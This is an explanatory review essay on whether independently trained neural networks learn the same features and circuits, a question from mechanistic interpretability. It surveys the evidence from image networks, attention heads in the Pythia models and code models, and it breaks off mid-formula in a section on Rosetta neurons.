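# Do different neural networks learn the same circuits? The evidence and the difficulty of testing it

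## What is the claim that networks learn the same circuits?

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, develop analogous internal parts when trained separately. The networks would represent similar properties of their inputs and connect those properties in similar ways, despite having different random starting points and perhaps different training data or designs. The conjecture matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's internal numbers to try to work out how it computes its answers. Researchers in this field usually analyse one network at a time, which takes a lot of work. Whether their results apply to other networks depends on whether the hypothesis is true, and in what form.

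### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest layers consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero, so that a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b puts out

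max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

That output is the neuron's activation for that input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps that reduce the network's errors on example data. A number called the seed fixes the starting weights and often the order of the training examples, so two seeds give two different runs of the same training procedure.

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a floppy ear, but many do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret because if each neuron responds to five things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

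Researchers usually study features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case. A layer of n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. This is called superposition. To recover the features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

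None of this is settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) cites language models that represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network, consisting of features or components and the weighted connections between them, that carries out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to an arc of a certain size at a certain angle. Their main inputs are simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights between an early detector and a later one tuned to the same angle form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights, so the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve appear at the right places along that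 arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation suppress it. Anyone who knows what the early neurons respond to can work out a method for detecting curves from the weights.

Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which also contains attention heads. These move information from some positions in the text to others. The best-known type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the head makes "Sally" a likelier next word (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer that links each token to the one before, and the two heads form a small circuit. Attention heads can also be polysemantic,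 meaning that one head has several unrelated functions (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Activations alone can mislead because they show only correlations. Detectors for fur texture and for whole dog bodies will be active on many of the same photographs, yet they represent different features. To learn what a part of the network causes, researchers use interventions, in which they change or remove (ablate) some of the network's internal state and measure the effects downstream. If someone removed the early curve detectors from InceptionV1 and the later ones still responded as before, the account above would be wrong.

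### Where the claim came from

The idea is older than this vocabulary. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned the same features or "radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly".

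They could not simply compare the first neuron of one network with the first neuron of another, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. If the neurons are shuffled and their weights move with them, the network computes the same thing. So they measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network, to find its closest match. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 92% in the fourth layer and 75% in the fifth.

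Part of the mismatch arose because each neuron was matched with only one neuron in the other network. In the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few neurons from one network could often predict a neuron in the other. This worked badly in the deeper layers, and Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand why. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, so the founding result of this literature is mixed.

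*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, proposed three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the fundamental units and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Li and colleagues had only compared neurons in networks of one design trained on one dataset, whereas universality also covers the connections and extends to other designs and tasks.

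In the essay, Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative but give a precedent for stating them boldly. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, survive in modern biology. The third, that cells form freely as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues admitted that their own evidence for universality was "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks. For proper evidence, they wrote, researchers would first have to characterise several features carefully and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then have to find the same pattern of weights between the features in each model.

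One argument for expecting networks to learn the same circuits starts from the first layer of image networks, where almost everyone accepts that training on natural photographs produces the same kind of striped edge detector. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for the similarity to stop at the first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) tentatively attributes the similarity to the data, on the grounds that photographs and texts have a structure that any network must reflect to learn them well. The opposing argument is that a task may have many equally good solutions, in which case a network's random starting point may determine which one it learns. Much of the disagreement is about how many good solutions real tasks allow and how strongly training favours one of them.

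### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the hypothesis in two. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles, but that each model implements them in features and circuits that are partly arbitrary. They made this distinction because their own results fit weak universality. The small networks they trained to combine permutations all used one family of circuits, but different runs used different members of that family.

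Weak universality is informative only if the family of solutions is small enough to exclude some possible ones. If the family contained every possible solution, weak universality would be true of any task and useless for predicting anything. For the permutation networks, mathematicians have a complete and finite list of the options. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a claim of weak universality there needs some other account of what the models could have learned but did not.

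Later reviews define weak and strong universality differently. Bereska and Gavves stay close to the 2023 definitions and report evidence for the weak form but not the strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. It defines strong universality as the internal representations themselves converging on a shared form. The survey also merges the universality hypothesis with the newer Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that independently trained models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve.

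The resulting claim is more cautious than the one in *Zoom In*. It is that models trained on similar tasks "tend to" develop similar representations or algorithms, to a degree that varies with size, architecture and training data. Barez and colleagues judge that the weak form of the claim is supported and the strong form is less well supported, partly because the similarity scores used as evidence for the strong form have proved fragile.

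Two networks can meet one version of "strong" and fail the other. They might hold the same features but combine them by different methods. They would then agree in representation, which Barez and colleagues treat as the more demanding test, without sharing a circuit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) complains that the original hypothesis "lacks operational specification", meaning that it comes with no procedure for deciding whether two networks match. It proposes that the features of networks trained from two different seeds do match, but only after rotating one network's activations to line up with the other's. On that view, whether two networks count as having the same representation can depend on whether the test allows a rotation.

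### The same across which changes?

Networks can differ in several ways. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what would justify generalizing a finding from one instance to another. The answer may depend on which of these properties differ.

The smallest change is a new seed, with everything else fixed, as in the experiment of Li and colleagues. The next is size, where the network keeps the same design but has more layers or wider ones. Researchers can also change the data, such as from one language to another, or the task, such as from naming objects to naming scenes. These two often change together because a new task usually has its own dataset. The largest change is architecture. For example, an image network built from small sliding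 filters and a transformer have different kinds of parts. Simon and colleagues list reports of similar representations across nearly all of these changes, and across training on images versus text, but they caution that the extent of the agreement is "not fully known" and depends on how one measures it.

Two networks with different architectures cannot share their starting weights, so comparing architectures always means comparing different starting points too. If a circuit varies from seed to seed, there is therefore little reason to expect it to stay the same under larger changes, such as a new architecture. But a circuit that appears with every seed may not appear in other kinds of network. It could result from a quirk of one training recipe, and comparing seeds within that recipe would not reveal this.

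When a comparison changes several things at once, any difference it finds is harder to explain. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, found that two models had circuits for the same concepts but handled them at different depths. The models differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, and the study acknowledges that its design cannot show which of these was responsible.

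### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could continue even if their third claim, universality, were false, but that the work would be very different. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and researchers must learn others afresh.

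Sawant and Krejčí, writing later, see more at risk. They call universality a fundamental premise of the field and write that without it, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure", since every network could have its own unrelated procedure for the same task. This overstates the case, because a researcher can confirm a circuit by intervening in the one model that contains it, even if no other model shares it. But without universality, researchers would have to start over with each new model.

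*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the more specific worry that if small networks trained on one simple task can learn circuits with nothing in common, a single large model might contain many such circuits for one task at once, and untangling them could be combinatorially hard. This infers the contents of one network from differences between networks, and it may not hold. If it does, even studying models one at a time would take much more work.

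Whether networks learn the same circuits also affects which models are worth studying. Small networks take little compute to train and are sometimes simple enough to understand completely. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, insights from small networks should carry over to the large models people use. If not, they think researchers should shift their effort towards automated methods that can interpret large models directly. Universality also matters for theory. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share, and so should be simpler to explain than the behaviour of any one system.

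The periodic table might be possible even without strong universality. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a catalogue could list every feature that networks may learn for a given task, though each network would contain only some of them. This would partly help safety work. An auditor who had traced a dangerous behaviour to a circuit in one model would know what to look for in the next, but would still have to check whether it was there.

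## What would make two circuits the same?

To check whether two networks share a circuit, a researcher needs to know what counts as the same circuit. Papers usually report a circuit as a list of locations, such as layer 3, head 1 and layer 4, head 2. The list identifies the circuit in the network studied, but it can't be used to find the circuit in another network, even one trained the same way from a different random seed.

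### Why the numbering is arbitrary

To see why the order of a layer's neurons makes no difference, take a layer of two neurons that both receive a single number x. The first puts out max(0, x − 1) and the second puts out max(0, 4 − x). The next layer multiplies the first output by 3 and the second by 2, then adds the results:

3 · max(0, x − 1) + 2 · max(0, 4 − x).

For x = 2 this is 3 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 7. Now swap the neurons and move all their weights with them. The neuron in first place computes max(0, 4 − x) and has the outgoing weight 2, and the neuron in second place computes max(0, x − 1) and has the outgoing weight 3. The sum is 2 · 2 + 3 · 1, which is still 7. The two versions agree for every other x as well, since all that has changed is the order of the terms in a sum. (The outgoing weights do have to move. If they stayed put, the answer for x = 2 would be 8.)

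Attention heads can also be reordered without changing what the model computes, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains. Pythia is a family of language models released with snapshots, or checkpoints, from throughout training. Its 14-million-parameter version has six layers with four heads each. The four heads in each layer can be ordered in 24 ways, so reordering heads alone gives 24⁶, or about 191 million, sets of weights that compute exactly the same function, and nothing in training favours one set over the others.

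In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a model link adjectives to their nouns. If the model were retrained with a new seed, there would be basically no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this again. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is. The layer number does mean something, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

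Weights do not reliably identify a circuit either. If a neuron uses the max(0, …) function, doubling its incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights does not change what the layer computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this freedom positive-scaling symmetry.

Researchers therefore match components by what they do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through networks trained from different seeds and paired each head with the one whose attention pattern was most similar. This avoids relying on how the heads are numbered, but the search always returns a best match, however weak, so researchers still have to decide which similarities matter. Letting a head match any head in the other network, not just those in the same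 layer, raised the scores slightly simply because there were more candidates.

### Trott's five axes

Trott proposes replacing the question of whether two circuits are the same with five separate questions, or axes. The approach follows neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by their gene expression, function, timing and connections even though no two brains have identical wiring. The table applies the five axes to one simple component, the previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The last column gives examples of claims a researcher might make, not results.

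| Axis | What the two circuits have in common | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job, wherever they are | Every network has heads that carry information forward from the previous token |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | They occupy the same layer, or the same fraction of the network's depth | These heads are halfway through the network |
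| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways | These heads come in the layer before an induction head |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry | The weights of these heads lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott does not treat the axes as equally important, or the list as complete. Trott considers induction heads promising because there is evidence of agreement on every axis except the configurational one. This slightly overstates the evidence, because an induction head is by definition part of a circuit with a previous-token head, which guarantees agreement on the relational axis. Finding a connection that the definition does not require would be more informative.

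The configurational axis is the hardest to test because of the freedoms described above. A head compares tokens using two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the second. Two heads with identical behaviour can therefore be far apart in weight-space. Before claiming that heads of one kind share a region, a researcher would have to compare something these changes don't affect, such as the product of the two matrices.

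### When previous-token heads form, and where

Trott applied two of the axes, the developmental and the positional, to previous-token heads. These are among the simplest transformer components, and knowing the previous token helps predict the next one, so even tiny models should have them. The test used 36 networks, with nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). The seeds come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), and each one changes both the starting weights and the training batches.

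Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through every network at 16 checkpoints. For each token, an attention head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. If A(i, j) is the share that head h gives to token j when processing token i, then the head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1).

The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1. Trott averaged the scores over sentences and followed the highest-scoring head in each network through training.

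Strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks, using only the logarithm of the training step, accounted for 95% of the variance. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher peaks.

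These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because 12 of the 16 checkpoints fall in the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, when the curve is mostly flat. Any two curves that stay low for most of those checkpoints and then rise will correlate strongly. A correlation is also unaffected by differences in height, such as the higher peaks in larger models. The stronger evidence is that the rise happens at about the same step in every network.

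Even that reveals little about previous-token heads in particular. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models begin to give non-random answers to multiple-choice questions at around step 1,000, and cite other work in which several kinds of circuit emerge between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. If many different circuits form in the same period, the fact that two circuits both formed then is weak evidence that they are the same.

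Agreement on position was weaker. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but not very consistently. Trott concludes that the heads appear at systematic times but not in systematic places. The conclusion about position is less secure, because a different measure, which compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, gave the same results for timing but not for position. Bali and colleagues compared seeds within one design and found that most heads' best match in the other network was at a similar depth, with more scatter in the middle layers.

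The biggest limit of the test, which Trott acknowledges, is that it measured attention patterns and not causal roles. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head draws on, but not what information the head passes along or whether any later component uses it. A head could score close to 1 without affecting the model's predictions. So the test compares *candidate* previous-token heads and doesn't show whether they have the same function.

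Testing that axis requires an intervention. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model from six seeds on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model must recall a secret code given earlier in the text. In one seed, Xu traced the task to four heads in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while removing four randomly chosen heads from the same layer had no effect. All six seeds learned the task, but each used different heads. The head numbers from one seed therefore wouldn't identify the relevant heads in another, but the same kind of ablation could be run on every seed.

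For more complicated tasks, even the layer can change with the seed. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott studied heads that help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies, in the same nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how networks develop in training, points out that the layers of the most important heads varied from seed to seed.

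### What, where and how in two code models

*What, Where, and How*, the July 2026 study of code models by Wilam, divides the question differently. It separates what a network represents from where in the network the processing happens and how it builds up from layer to layer. (This last part concerns depth in a finished network. Trott's developmental axis concerns time in training.)

The study tests two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on both Python and Rust. Including both languages helps show whether a difference in depth between the models is general or specific to one language, because each model's results can be compared across the two.

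Wilam used the same procedure in all four cases, for 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For the Python "for" loop, every prompt contains a loop, but everything else varies, such as whether the loop runs over a list or a range. The neurons active on every prompt make up the concept's circuit. A second set of prompts contains the word "for" where it isn't a keyword, such as in a comment. Neurons also active on these prompts may be responding to the word rather than the loop, so Wilam sets them aside. The share of the circuit that remains, called the concept fraction, measures how much of it is specific to the concept.

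By this measure, the concepts ranked similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But for both languages, the share of concept-specific neurons peaked at around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. That is roughly two thirds of the way through Qwen and one fifth of the way through DeepSeek, so the peaks differ in relative depth too. For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits had an early spike at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew steadily.

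Wilam concludes that circuits in different networks represent the same things, but not always in the same place or in the same way. If that is right, a list of concepts from one model is a useful guide to another, but a technique tuned to a particular layer has to be retuned for each new model.

The correlation shows only that concepts with a lot of dedicated circuitry in one model tend to have a lot in the other, not that the two circuits do the same computation. Wilam argues that the concept fraction depends largely on how ambiguous the keyword is. If so, the fractions could correlate because both models learned the same language, even if they process loops by quite different methods.

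The study's conclusions are seriously limited because it compares only two models. Its label "model-determined" means that location differed between these two models and stayed the same across languages. Wilam also reports that several measurements fall into two coherent processing styles, late and sharp in Qwen, early and smooth in DeepSeek. But any set of differences between two models can be read as two styles. Wilam accepts that the coherence could be coincidence and proposes testing whether the same traits occur together in a third model.

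There are also problems with the measurements. Wilam used the same threshold for both models and every layer, counting a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation was above 0.5. If activations are generally larger in one model, or in its later layers, more neurons will pass this threshold for reasons unrelated to the concept. Something like this happens in Qwen, where nearly every neuron in the late layers counts as part of the circuit. The causal tests are also limited, covering only Python in Qwen. Of the seven concepts with reported results, four clearly passed, two were marginal, and "break" failed because removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a bigger effect than removing its supposed circuit.

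### Is it enough that two circuits do the same thing?

In both studies, networks agreed on some axes and disagreed on others. One could argue that the disagreements don't matter because two circuits with the same function are the same circuit, wherever and whenever they form. Trott accepts much of this, treating function as the minimum standard and probably the only axis on which circuits must match. The other axes describe additional similarities. It is still useful to know if two circuits with the same function form at different times, especially if the difference tracks something else about the models, such as their size. Matches on several axes also give more reason to trust that the functional match is real.

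This leaves open what "the same function" means, which depends on how much detail we use to describe the function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a task where a network must decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. One method is to sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order. Another is to look for duplicates, since a list that is missing one number must repeat another. Both methods give the right answer for every list, so they have the same function if we compare only their answers, but few people would call them the same circuit.

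At the other extreme, a description that includes every weight would make almost any two networks different. Sun and Toneva conclude that asking whether two networks share an interpretation (their word for a human-readable account of the method) makes no sense until a level of detail is fixed. They also argue against comparing circuits pair by pair, because many different circuits can carry out the same method. Instead, they treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

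Nobody can list every such network, so researchers approximate by making variants of each network, altering parts that its circuit does not use. They measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two networks count as equivalent.

To test this, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for the list task, four based on sorting and two on counting. They built each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the method could not tell two programs apart, the sorting programs scored an average of 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting programs. Programs with the same general strategy were therefore partly alike by this measure, which suggests that sameness can be a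 matter of degree.

Sun and Toneva knew the correct answers in this test because they had written the programs themselves. Nobody has those answers for a trained language model. But the example shows that before using Trott's functional axis, a researcher has to say whether the function is "detects complete lists" or "detects complete lists by sorting", because two networks may both detect complete lists when only one of them does it by sorting.

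### Which networks does a finding apply to?

Even with a criterion of sameness, a researcher has examined only some networks and usually wants to draw conclusions about others. *Position* notes that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from another seed, or earlier in training.

Trott describes this as a sampling problem. Psychologists who want to learn about people in general study a sample, and they have learned to worry when it is mostly English speakers from rich Western countries. For language models, the population itself is unclear. It could be every model trained with the same recipe but a different random seed, every transformer, or every network that predicts text, and nobody knows what a representative sample of the larger groups would look like. Existing models are a poor sample because companies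 and research groups built them for their own purposes.

One objection is that none of this matters because interpretability is about understanding particular models. Trott agrees that generalization would then be no concern, but replies that the field does seem to want general results, since researchers search for universal circuits. Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in each new model directly. Trott replies that researchers would then have a lot of data on individual models but would still need concepts for describing how the models resemble one another. That seems right for the science, but someone who only needs to check one model before release would have much less need to extrapolate if the automated tools were good.

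Trott also considers the objection that the previous-token test was too easy, since it looked for a very simple component in closely related models. Trott replies that the easy test was deliberate, because if generalization fails here, there is little hope for it elsewhere. But success in an easy case doesn't show that generalization will hold in harder ones, and even here the agreement on position was limited.

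The narrow population also limits what we can conclude from the timing result. All Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step, so 1,000 steps always correspond to about 2 billion tokens. We therefore can't tell from Trott's data whether the timing depends on the number of steps or the number of tokens. Testing this would require training models with a different batch size.

A last practical objection is that most developers do not release multiple seeds or checkpoints. Trott agrees that this makes the problem hard, but points out that the problem is no less important and that some axes do not require these releases. Comparing positions, for example, requires several networks but not their training history.

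Researchers who can train the networks themselves can at least define a population and sample from it. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released many runs of the language model BERT that differ only in their random seeds, along with a statistical method that treats both the seeds and the test questions as random samples, so that its conclusions apply to the training procedure rather than to a single run. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fitted two rules, one based on counting and one on nesting. Having that many models made it possible to distinguish components that were necessary for a rule from those that merely tended to accompany it.

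A single training run can be unrepresentative even of other runs with the same recipe. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs of each of five Pythia sizes and found two outliers, both among the ten runs with 410 million parameters. In both, the training error had suddenly spiked.

Large commercial models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so some extrapolation is unavoidable. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel raised about animal experiments. To know that a result in rats holds for humans, researchers must know that the relevant mechanism is the same in both, but if they already knew the human mechanism, they would not need the rat experiment.

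Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where important differences are likely. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but experiments had not found the same effect in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxins to people to see which animal was the better guide, but they could compare how the three species break the poison down. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a stage where rats and humans do not. The rat was therefore the better model, and researchers could conclude this without tracing the whole process in humans.

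For a circuit, the equivalent would be to check a few parts that are likely to differ in the new network before assuming that the rest is there. Toxicologists knew that metabolism often decides whether a substance causes cancer, but researchers don't yet know which parts of a circuit are likely to differ. The only way to find out is to compare networks that they have already analyzed in detail.

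## What do image networks have in common?

The first evidence for universality came from image networks, and it is strongest for their earliest layers. Many neurons in the first layer become Gabor filters, which are small patches of weights in alternating positive and negative stripes that fade towards the border. Each one responds to an edge or a set of stripes at a particular angle and spacing. Most of the other neurons respond to colour contrasts.

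AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the boom in deep learning, has two unconnected branches in its first two layers because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. After training, one branch contained black-and-white Gabor filters and the other contained colour detectors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division of features appears every time someone retrains AlexNet, and in other designs with two early branches. It also appears in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet, whose labels mostly name objects.

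Voss and colleagues also looked at InceptionV1, whose first layers have no branches. The main pattern in the weights between its first two layers again separated colour from black and white, whichever photo dataset the network was trained on. This is evidence about connections as well as features, because the pattern describes which first-layer neurons feed which second-layer neurons.

### Curve detectors

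Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubt. The ones they studied are in an early layer of InceptionV1 and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detector prefers one orientation, and its activation falls gradually as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Together the detectors cover all orientations. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, adds that brightness, texture and colour have little effect on their responses, and that they are active at only about 10% of positions in an image.

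The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form an arc of positive values. If the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the detectors align better. The pattern also rotates with the orientation of the later detector, so the weights for one detector look like a rotated copy of those for another.

Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves:

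1. When a computer adjusts an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, the result contains curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or ones at a slightly different angle.
3. Artificial images of curves activate it near its preferred angle, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
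4. If researchers rotate a photograph that activates one detector, its activation fades and the next detector in the family takes over.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that draw on it respond to shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Researchers can set weights by hand to follow the same method, and the resulting neurons behave much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) confirmed this for a range of radii and orientations.

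Together these make a strong case for curve detectors in InceptionV1, although Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare second pattern also activates the neurons. They then reported curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three classifiers with different designs, and in networks trained on Places365, a version of the scene collection. For these other networks, the essay gives only the first kind of evidence, pictures of the detectors, and none of the last three, which test the circuit. The comparison shows that several networks have neurons that respond most strongly to curves, but not that the networks detect curves in the same way.

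### High-low frequency detectors

The second feature is the high-low frequency detector, which responds where there is fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes over short distances, while a smooth or blurred area has a low one. These detectors help the network find the edges of objects. They also respond to some changes within a single object, such as the border between the brushed metal and the shiny screen of a music player.

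*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 and explains how they are formed. Their strongest inputs come from two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of angle. The low-frequency group has positive weights on one side of the detector's field of view and negative weights on the other, and the high-frequency group has the reverse. The arrangement of the two sides determines the detector's orientation.

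The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. They also split the weights leading into the detectors into two components for AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, another relative of InceptionV1. In each of these three networks, one component represented high frequencies and the other low frequencies, and their spatial patterns were nearly opposite.

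The evidence on frequency detectors goes beyond the "anecdotal" evidence in *Zoom In*. That essay's standard of proof is finding the same features joined by the same weights in many models. The frequency detectors came closest to this standard in the early work, but they meet it only partly, because the matching pattern of weights was between two layers in four networks.

The method for splitting the weights returns two components whenever researchers ask for two, so only what the components represent counts as evidence. The researchers checked this in InceptionV1 by measuring responses to artificial patterns of different frequencies, but in the other networks they relied on pictures of what each component responds to most strongly. In the version of AlexNet trained on Places, they found only "candidate" detectors.

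### Correlated neurons can be different features

Olah and colleagues set such a demanding standard because detectors for different features can be correlated, as with the fur-texture and dog-body detectors mentioned earlier. Imagine 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show dogs and 20 show other furry animals. If the dog detector is active on the 100 dog photographs and the fur detector on all 120, their correlation is 0.90. A picture of a bear would distinguish them, but the test set may contain few such pictures.

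In 2015, Li and colleagues checked whether each neuron had a match with a correlation above 0.5 in another network. The fur and dog detectors would easily pass that threshold, so even some of the matched neurons may represent different features.

One-to-one pairing could also miss real agreement. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might represent faces with six neurons and another with five. The sixth neuron would then be paired with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent faces equally well. Their results for the early layers support this. When they predicted neurons in one network from weighted sums of neurons in the other, they needed an average of 4.7 neurons to predict one in the first layer and 2.5 to predict one in the second. Using correlation as the measure seems to have mattered less. When they used mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear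 relationships, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

A neuron without a match may also represent part of a shared feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found that at least some seemingly uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features. Comparing single neurons would miss these features.

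### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight networks with very different designs and purposes, whereas Li and colleagues had varied only the starting weights. Five of the networks analyse images and three generate them. Some were trained with labels, some with captions and some with neither. The researchers ran 1,600 generated images through the networks and correlated the neurons' activations position by position, allowing matches between any two layers. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches.

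The researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts for a given set of images and networks. Some were parts of objects, such as a person's head or hand, and others were more basic properties, such as contours and shading. The researchers could empty a glass of beer or remove the food from a plate by searching for an image in which a concept's neurons were less active. This suggests the matches are meaningful, but it is weaker evidence than an ablation because the search can also change many other activations in the generator.

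Like other correlations, these matches don't establish what the neurons respond to. In one picture of a dog with its tongue hidden, the matched neurons in two networks were active where the tongue would normally be, so they may have been responding to the tongue's surroundings instead of the tongue. The method also failed on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

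Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to image networks with up to 5 billion parameters, this time including diffusion models that work in one step. They paired networks of similar size and counted neurons that were each other's single closest match. The count R grew with the average number of neurons x according to

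R = c · x^α,

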